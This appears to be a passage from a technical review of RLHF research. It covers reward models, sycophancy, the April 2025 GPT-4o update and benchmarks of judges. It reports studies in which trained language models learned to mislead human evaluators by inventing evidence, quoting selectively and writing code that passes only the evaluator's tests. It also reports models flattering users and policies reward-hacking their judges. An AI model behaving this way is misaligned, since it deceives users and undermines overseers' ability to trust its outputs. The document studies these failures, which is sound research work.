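The share of correct answers barely moved. If we treat it as constant, we can calculate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The change in approval is the increase in approvals of wrong answers plus the increase in approvals of right ones, and the change in the evaluators' error rate is the first increase minus the second. On this assumption, the Chatbot Arena reward raised approvals of wrong answers by 8.4 points and approvals of right ones by 1.0. The task-specific reward raised approvals of wrong answers by 10.8 points and lowered approvals of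 right ones by 4.8. Wrong answers therefore account for nearly all of the gain in the first case and more than all of it in the second.

### How the false positives were counted

A false positive here is a wrong answer that an evaluator approved. Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, because training might have changed which questions it got wrong, and errors on harder questions could be harder to spot.

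The sample, designed for this comparison, had 100 questions that both versions answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. The false-positive rates are therefore based on about 100 questions for each reward. If the judgements are independent, the 24-point rise has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

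The approval figures are less reliable. The sample does not mirror the dataset, so the team had to reweight it to estimate approval, correctness and evaluator error for QuALITY as a whole. If the two versions differ in correctness on 40 per cent of all questions, for example, the 50 sampled questions where they differ represent 40 per cent of the dataset and the other 200 represent the rest. Each of the 50 then counts 2.7 times as much as each of the 200, so a few verdicts among the 50 could change a gain of 6 points considerably.

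### How wrong answers became convincing

The model made up evidence both before and after training. Its inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical before training, but evaluators found them persuasive afterwards. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which is hard to catch even for someone who checks the quotation.

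The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up supporting the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued for the same option throughout, and its faulty causal reasoning was subtler.

A parallel experiment with a 7-billion-parameter programming model had a similar result. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. After training, approval by ten student programmers rose by 14.3 points, and their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8 per cent of the full test suite but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The starting model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

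Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes on both versions, so they did not give the trained model less time. Error rates rose for 71 per cent of them with the task-specific reward and for 76 per cent with the Chatbot Arena reward, so the averages were not due to a few gullible people. In the most informative check, the researchers trained a model on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than they had under the learned rewards, so reinforcement learning as such was not the cause.

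The time limit matters a great deal because a 5,000-token passage takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators could only search it for support. The experiment varied neither the time limit nor the size of the model. With half an hour, evaluators would presumably have caught more errors. A larger model could change the result in either direction. It would answer more questions correctly, which gives a reward more true answers to reinforce, but it would probably also argue better for its wrong ones.

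### The missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem when they tried to build on the code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traces much of the result to what they regard as major bugs. Both reward models scored arguments using only the question and the two options, without the passage, so they could reward plausibility but had almost no way to reward truth. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. When the team checked these shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 89 per cent of those in the training set as lacking the information needed to answer.

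The policy's accuracy was near 50 per cent before and after training, the rate expected from guessing between two options. When the critics reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. It could hardly have learned to answer correctly with so little information, so the finding that correctness barely changed is weak evidence.

They then fixed the set-up for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The fall in accuracy with the original code must therefore have depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

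The original team replied that it left the passage out deliberately, because a reward model without the document imitates people who lack the time to check long documents. It added that training software commonly cuts long inputs. But the 2024 paper mentions neither choice and calls its pipeline standard, and the critics are right on that point. A developer training a model to answer questions about a document would normally give the reward model the document. The original design is closer to training on open questions, where a preference reward model has no source text and must rely on what it learned in training.

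The experiment still supports a narrower conclusion, that arguments optimised for a judge that could not check them also persuaded people who had the passage and a few minutes to look at it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how persuasive the repaired model's remaining errors are. A policy can become more accurate while the errors it still makes become harder to spot. The critics object less to the programming experiment. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

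### Agreement, and who is being agreed with

A model can gain approval without being right by arguing persuasively. It can also do so by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy and independent judgement first, one to be supportive, and one to agree even if that made it less accurate. The fourth had no such instructions.

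The researchers first put questions from TruthfulQA to each version and had a simulated user press repeatedly for a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without instructions, 44.7 per cent for the supportive one and 8.7 per cent for the most agreeable one. All four scored between 53 and 54 per cent on ordinary test questions without any pressure, so they had nearly the same knowledge and differed mainly in how readily they changed their answers under pressure.

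Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. They rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. Extra agreeableness brought no further gain over the version without instructions, which already sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time in three benchmark tests where 50 per cent would be neutral.

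This does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no correct answer, and the accuracy measurements came from a different task. The instructions also changed the tone, not just the amount of agreement, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its opinions. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both problems. In their second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts across versions.

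People also favoured sycophantic answers in two other experiments. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, both in a live conversation and in a hypothetical one.

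People who merely read such answers seem less impressed. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that express an opinion and had a language model produce two versions of each answer, one more flattering than the other. Human judges preferred the flattering version only about half the time. They were reading replies to someone else's supposed opinions, whereas participants in the other three studies were, or imagined being, the person the chatbot agreed with. That could explain the difference, though no study here varied only that factor. If it does, ratings from users would carry more of this bias than ratings from hired labellers, who usually judge answers to other people's prompts.

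### Length, layout and confidence

The effect of length on approval is harder to study because longer answers often contain more. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest tendency for the chosen answer in preference data to be longer, and no single feature, including length, separates chosen from rejected answers well. Researchers cannot tell from such data whether people liked the length or the content.

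Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wordiness on preferences by rewriting answers. A language model made an answer wordier while keeping the substance, then rewrote that version to be less wordy, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disfavoured answers with more of these features, with a correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices. The correlation was +0.36 for a reward model trained on popular preference data.

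A mild preference for lists in the training data can become a strong one in a reward model. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the formatted answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one of the two had a list. When the answers differed mainly in format, reward models scored the formatted one higher 89.5 per cent of the time. Part of this increase comes from turning a preference rate into scores. A reward model that had learned the 65.5 per cent preference perfectly, and nothing else, would score every formatted answer slightly above its plain counterpart, and so would always rank the formatted answer first. The 65.5 per cent may also overstate people's preference for lists, since the formatted answers in the training data could have been better in other ways.

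Presentation still influences experts, but their expertise seems to limit the harm. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected judgements from more than 736 clinicians on answers to medical questions. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician chose the better of two answers and rated both for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate in only 2.1 per cent of cases, and the one they had rated more harmful in 4.0 per cent. But in 39 per cent of cases the chosen answer was rated no more accurate than the rejected one, mostly because the two were tied, so something other than accuracy must have decided the choice.

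Elhassan and colleagues predicted the choices from different sets of features, using a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55, length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59, and all the features together reached 0.73. Because 0.55 and 0.59 add up to far more than 0.73, the two groups largely overlap, and answers that clinicians found accurate also tended to be the ones they found clear and complete. Elhassan and colleagues call the second group surface features, but that label doesn't suit completeness, since a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is worse in substance.

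These numbers also don't capture errors that the clinicians missed. A missed error affected neither the choice nor the accuracy rating, so the two would agree. Clinicians who liked an answer may also have rated it generously on everything. Wen's experiment could detect missed errors because it had an independent answer key.

Confident wording may also bias people's judgements, but there is less evidence for this. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as evidence that people approve of flawed answers that sound assertive. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's website for comparing chatbots, lists confident tone, length and emojis as possible biases in the site's votes, but does not measure the effect of tone.

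### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Despite their criticism, Chandna's team accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in products, where the feedback came from users instead of paid annotators. The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

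OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

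An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.3 points higher. At equal weights, the candid answer's lead shrinks to 0.05, and with 60 per cent of the weight on thumbs, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the candid answer by 55 in the optimal policy, but a lead of 0.05 multiplies them by only 1.6. Most of the protection against flattery is therefore lost well before the flattering answer scores higher.

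OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the trial more weight than the testers' unease, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about causes than a laboratory study. OpenAI released several changes together and has not published a comparison that removes them one at a time. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and it was explaining a public failure of its own product. In Wen's experiment, by contrast, the two versions differed only in the reward training, blinded evaluators judged both, and a third version trained on true correctness served as a control. This design supports a causal claim about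 that pipeline, although the pipeline turned out to be unusual.

OpenAI's account is better evidence on whether such failures get past a large developer's safeguards, because a small laboratory experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model could not have shown that a positive user trial would override the doubts of experienced testers. OpenAI's trial compared two versions and probably measured correctly which one users preferred, but it could not show that what they liked was a problem. Neither source measures how user feedback affected factual errors, since OpenAI's account is about flattery and gives no error rates.

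### What developers report about factual errors

Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not by itself stop a release. After the episode, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to hold back a release.

For the GPT-5 models, the company published error rates on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, graded by a language model with web access. According to the news site Aigazine, which reported the figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, they were as follows for the versions that reason before answering:

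| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessor on both measures, so newer models are not always more accurate. The two measures also give very different impressions of the same model. Answers in Rajendhran's tests of claim checkers typically contained 23 claims. If GPT-5.2's answers contained as many and its errors were independent, about 17 per cent of answers would contain an error. The reported figure is much lower, at 5.8 per cent, perhaps because errors cluster in a few bad answers, ChatGPT's answers contain fewer claims, or many of the errors are too small to count as major.

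OpenAI lists factuality among the main gains of its GPT-6 models, released from September 2026. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the two smaller models' progress to training methods similar to those of the larger GPT-6 Astra. The hallucinations chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one test, performance in cases flagged by users. The October documents for later models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), use the same heading.

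Flagged cases are a sensible place to look for errors because they come from real use and somebody cared enough to complain. But they are a selected sample, so their error rate is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary conversations. Users also flag a case only if they notice something wrong. If training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing, as it did for Wen's evaluators, users will flag fewer of them, and the questions on which a model misleads people most successfully will be the most likely to be missing from the test.

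## Tests of judges on fixed answers, and whether they predict training results

Developers usually test reward models on fixed answers first, because training a policy against every candidate to see which works best would take too much computation. A single run with a judge that reasons took Liu and colleagues about five days on 64 graphics processors. Each test item has a question, one answer labelled as better and one or more labelled as worse. A reward model passes the item if it gives the better answer the highest score, and its accuracy is the share of items it passes. With two answers per item, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent.

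These tests check only the order of the scores, so a reward model that scores answer A 0.01 above answer B gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 above. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would barely favour A with a gap of 0.01, but would almost never write B with a gap of 5.

### Factual errors against style

In many early tests, a stronger language model wrote the better answer and a weaker one wrote the worse answer, so a reward model could pass by recognising the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write both. For the chat part of the test, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into a copy of a correct answer. The test kept the 129 chat questions for which people confirmed that the original was right and the copy wrong. Another 1,198 questions cover mathematics, code and safety.

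Every answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The styles match in the three "normal" comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones, and the wrong answer does in the three "hard" ones. A judge that scored answers only on style, favouring the more elaborate, would get 100 per cent on the easy comparisons, 0 on the hard ones and about 50 overall.

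In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. At β = 0.1, that lead of 0.18 multiplies the odds of the longer wrong answer over the right one by six.

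The best reward model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0 per cent on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal ones and 46.6 on hard ones, where guessing at random would score 50. A few models did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, scored 69.4 on hard comparisons and 57.5 on easy ones. Even the normal comparisons are not quite free of style effects, because the long wrong answers in the chat part average about 16 per cent more tokens than the right ones in the same style.

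*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods of correcting for style consistently raised scores on the hard comparisons but lowered them on the easy ones.

Progress on the planted factual errors has been slow, at least among small judges. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compared about twenty judges. The paper's own judge, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest overall score on RM-Bench, 75.7 per cent, against 72.5 for GPT-4o. On the chat part, which contains the planted errors, it scored 71.2, a level several reward models had already reached in 2024. The chat part has 129 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The comparison includes no large general model newer than GPT-4o, and the strongest current models may do much better.

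*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which later papers now use widely, includes a larger test of factual errors. Each item in its main sections has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The 475 factuality questions come from real conversations with chatbots. Some of the answers are ordinary model output, and others come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Two language models independently labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the team kept only the answers whose two labels matched.

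| Judge (June 2025) | Factuality | Average of six sections |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 77.7% |

A judge that does well in one section may do poorly in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a higher average than Claude Opus 4 but scores 15 points lower on spotting factual errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model still led the public ranking in March 2026. Small judges that use rubrics they write themselves do far worse. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), several scored between 44 and 51 per cent on factuality, and one dropped from 50.9 to 45.3 per cent when it used a rubric.

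These scores depend on the labels being correct. If both labelling models missed an error in an answer, the answer is labelled correct, and a judge that catches the error loses the point. The Malik team checked only a sample of the items by hand.

Scores also depend heavily on the test. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets 93.8 per cent on the original RewardBench, 75.8 on RewardBench 2 and 67.3 on RM-Bench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the original RewardBench as close to saturation. It also uses JudgeBench, a set of hard problems with objectively correct answers, on which GPT-4o and leading reward models reach only about 64 per cent. Newer tests cover more kinds of bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses one with separate sets for biases including length, appeals to authority, assertiveness and sycophancy, and another with 1,000 pairs in which people chose the answer with the less elaborate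 style.

### Judges that write before they score

A standard reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. A generative reward model still produces text. Given a question and two answers, it usually writes a critique or a chain of reasoning, and it ends with a label such as "A" or "B". In the simplest form of training, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label.

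Judges that write critiques usually go through two stages of training. In the first, they imitate evaluations by a stronger model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model compare pairs of answers that already had preference labels. It listed criteria, gave a verdict on each, and chose a winner. The team discarded evaluations with the wrong winner and trained the smaller judges on 20,000 of the rest. In the second stage, the judge writes its own evaluations, and GRPO reinforces those with better outcomes. The team used 5,000 pairs on which the judge had been right in two to six of eight attempts, so that most groups of evaluations would contain both right and wrong choices.

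A judge can reach the right verdict and still write a poor critique. When only the final verdict earned a reward, the second stage raised the share of correct verdicts from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent. But the share of correct verdicts on individual criteria, measured by comparing the critiques with people's written feedback, fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The judge had apparently learned to pick a winner by other means and write criteria that supported the choice.

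To prevent this, Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a second model that sees one criterion at a time and does not see the judge's overall choice. The judge earned extra reward when its verdict on a criterion matched the second model's. During training, the judge also received guidance from good reference rubrics. With both additions, it was right on 65.8 per cent of individual criteria and 76.7 per cent of final verdicts. Its reasoning improved much more than its final verdicts did, and an accuracy test would measure only the improvement in final verdicts.

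### Turning a verdict into a reward

If a judge scores answers one at a time, GRPO can use those scores directly as rewards, but a judge that compares two answers only outputs which one is better. A common solution is to compare each new answer with a reference answer and use the probability of the winning label as the reward.

Training a policy on a judge's label probabilities works poorly if the judge reasons first. Its reasoning has usually determined the label already, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and gives little information about how much better the answer is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a standard and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same preferences. The generative one was clearly better at ranking fixed answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used its label probabilities to train a policy.

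Their alternative is to have the judge compare the sampled answers with each other and to reward each answer by the number of others it beats. Suppose a judge ranks the ferry answers A, C, D, B, because it gives C credit for a free car park without detecting that the car park is invented. The rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the GRPO advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the invented car park more likely to appear in answers, and the correct but incomplete answer D less likely.

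Any consistent ranking of four answers gives these same four advantages. Neighbours in the ranking always differ by one win, whether the gap in quality between them is large or tiny, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that win counts reflect differences in quality. The top answer also gets the same advantage whether all four answers are right or all four are wrong.

The paper's second method avoids part of this problem by comparing every new answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers from a reference policy. If all four new answers lose to every anchor, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The paper presents anchors as a way to save computation, but they do so only when the set of anchors is small. With 16 new answers, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, while comparing each answer with 8 anchors takes 128.

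Judgements can also contradict each other, with A beating C, C beating D and D beating A. The team asked the judge about each pair eight times and took the majority verdict. Where the answers competed with each other, the team resolved any cycle in favour of the better-supported preferences. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before answering, with judges of the same size. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answers to a baseline's, and MMLU-Redux tests knowledge.

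| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 55.4% |
| Standard reward model | 33.2% | 52.7% |
| Generative, label probability | 35.8% | 51.4% |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7% | 55.1% |
| Same, with eight votes per pair | 40.0% | 57.3% |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4% | 55.4% |
| Same, with eight votes per pair | 41.3% | 56.9% |

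Every reward improved the judge's ratings of the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2, but the standard reward model and the label probabilities lowered the policy's score on the knowledge test. Counting wins left that score about the same, and voting raised it by one or two points. Better ratings therefore did not always come with better knowledge scores, even though the experiments all used the same training questions.

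### From accuracy to a trained policy

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a test and the quality of the policy it produces. The size of the gap depends on how the reward model is used.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts well how reward models perform in best-of-n sampling, which closely resembles the test. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per question across seven sets of tasks. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on these tasks, and the factuality section was the best predictor. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, although it is the closest of the seven to plain factual question answering.

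They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 per cent gave roughly equal results, around the 60.3 that DPO achieves with the same preference data. Some of the most accurate reward models gave much worse results, often failing to improve the policy at all. These started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu 3 model. Both families descend from the same base model, so even a modest difference in later training seems to matter.

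Earlier evidence was also mixed. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of trained policies, against 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but that comparison used only four reward models and neither correlation was significant at the 5 per cent level. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. In the November 2026 comparison by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, the reward model ArmoRM averaged 79.1 per cent on two accuracy tests and RubricRM averaged 76.3. However, DPO training on RubricRM's preferences gave the better policy, which won 41.3 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 38.1 per cent for the policy trained on ArmoRM's preferences.

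Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested the link more systematically. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used ArmoRM as a stand-in for true quality. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training questions gave similar results.

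Their explanation is that accuracy counts every misranking equally, while training does not. If a reward model overrates a bad answer but still scores it below the policy's average, training discourages that answer anyway. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first.

Some judging errors help training. In a simplified model, an answer's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average score. Suppose the policy writes the complete ferry answer (A) 1 per cent of the time and the half-answer (D) 40 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge gives A a score of 1, D a score of 0.8 and everything else −1. The average score is −0.26, so A's rate is 0.01 × 1.26 = 0.013 and D's is 0.40 × 1.06 = 0.42. D grows more than thirty times as fast as A and crowds it out. A judge that wrongly scored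 D at −1 would get the policy to the complete answer sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best answer is rare enough.

They saw this effect in a small experiment with two formatting instructions per question. When the policy was much more likely to satisfy one instruction than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both could get it to learn both, though in some other cases partial credit worked better.

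They also propose a corrected accuracy, which ignores a misranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results also stayed below 0.4.

Shang and colleagues proved that errors on rare answers are harmless for a fixed amount of training, and the longer training lasts, the rarer the answers must be for the guarantee to hold. This does not contradict the calculation by Dandapanthula and colleagues that one overrated answer in a thousand can take over the optimal policy, because that calculation describes the end point of training. A fixed test set may therefore predict the early part of a training run reasonably well and miss what happens later.

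### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues followed policies long enough to see this happen. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model's judgements in place of human preferences. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

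The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output only the score. The judges with reasoning had up to 8 billion parameters and first learned to imitate both the reference judge's written reasoning and its score. GRPO then penalised them by an amount that grew with the square of the difference between their score and the reference judge's. The main effect of this second stage was to reduce malformed output from 5–10 per cent of evaluations to under 1 per cent.

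On 738 held-out examples, the team measured agreement with the reference judge using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning from 41.7 to 87.8. The judges with reasoning reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. The two kinds of judge scored about the same on fixed answers, so a developer relying on this test would probably have preferred the cheaper one.

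The team then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score their answers to 1,000 new instructions. Whether or not the training judge reasoned, the policies eventually got nearly the maximum score from it. With judges that did not reason, the reference judge's scores rose at first and then collapsed, which is reward hacking. Making these judges larger raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply.

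Liu and colleagues varied the training of the judges to find out why:

| Judge | Agreement with reference | Reference judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | high scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | high scores |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | reward hacking |
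| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | better than low effort, worse than high |

The judge with the highest agreement with the reference judge, 89.7, still led to reward hacking. It did not reason, but it received a rubric written by the reference judge for each instruction. The 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning agreed with the reference less often, but produced policies that scored far better. In this experiment, ranking the judges by agreement on fixed answers did not match ranking them by how well their policies scored.

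Judges that learned to reason through GRPO alone, without first imitating the reference judge's reasoning, still led to reward hacking. A Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned but had no fine-tuning improved the policies only slightly. Policies improved more as the judge's reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, which corresponded to about 43, 200 and 980 tokens per evaluation. For judges without reasoning, a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking at any of the four strengths tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

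The pattern also held for judges that compared answers in pairs. After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 94.8 per cent with it. Each answer's reward was its share of wins within its group, much as in the method of Wang, Zhu and colleagues. The policy trained without judge reasoning hacked the reward, while the policy trained with it scored highly with the reference judge. Training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long as training with individual scores.

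The high scores came partly from outputs that exploited weaknesses in the judges, including the reference judge and GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark. Imitation may therefore have helped because a small judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge also scores well with the reference judge. A small judge trained in another way would have different weaknesses, and exploiting them would not raise the reference judge's scores. The experiment cannot separate this effect from better judgement by the small judge, because the final measure of quality also came from a language model.

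A fixed test could hardly have caught the problem, because its answers came from existing models and the policies found their most successful strategies only after hundreds of training steps. To cover those strategies, a test would need to include answers from policies already trained against the judge.

The tasks were also general instructions, many with no factually correct answer. The reference judge's own instructions put following the user's request first and listed accuracy among several other considerations. The collapse of the judges without reasoning is strong evidence about general-purpose scoring, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether any policy became more or less truthful.

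## Training with errors marked sentence by sentence

In 2023, Wu and colleagues developed fine-grained RLHF to avoid penalising true sentences for the errors around them. Their annotators marked the location and type of each error.

### Three kinds of error

The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need answers of several sentences. Each question came with Wikipedia passages chosen to contain the relevant information. The starting policy was T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, which the team first trained to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. For each of the remaining training questions, annotators read one answer from this policy and marked:

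- irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, recorded for each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons)
- facts that the passages contradict or do not mention, recorded for each sentence
- missing information, recorded for the answer as a whole

The second kind of mark measures faithfulness, because annotators checked facts only against the passages.

The segment sizes are based on how well annotators agreed. Two annotators marking the same answer rarely chose the same start and end for an error, but they agreed on 83 per cent of sub-sentences when judging relevance, 92 per cent of sentences when judging facts, and 85 per cent of whole answers when judging completeness. Marking one answer took about six minutes, roughly as long as comparing four answers in pairs, while writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

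The team trained a separate reward model on each kind of mark. The relevance and factuality models give a segment +1 if they predict no error and −1 otherwise. The completeness model, trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, gives the whole answer a score with no fixed range.

### Where each reward lands

Each reward goes to the last token of the segment it concerns. The reward for token t is

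r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ [t ends segment j] × wₖ × Rₖ(j) − β log(π(token) / π₀(token))

where k runs over the three reward models, j runs over the segments that model k scores, and wₖ is the model's weight. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term is the KL penalty.

Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. In their illustration, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence claims, falsely, that it takes longer. The second correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. Both sentences are relevant and neither contains a comma. If the completeness score is 1, the rewards before the KL penalty are:

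| Token | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
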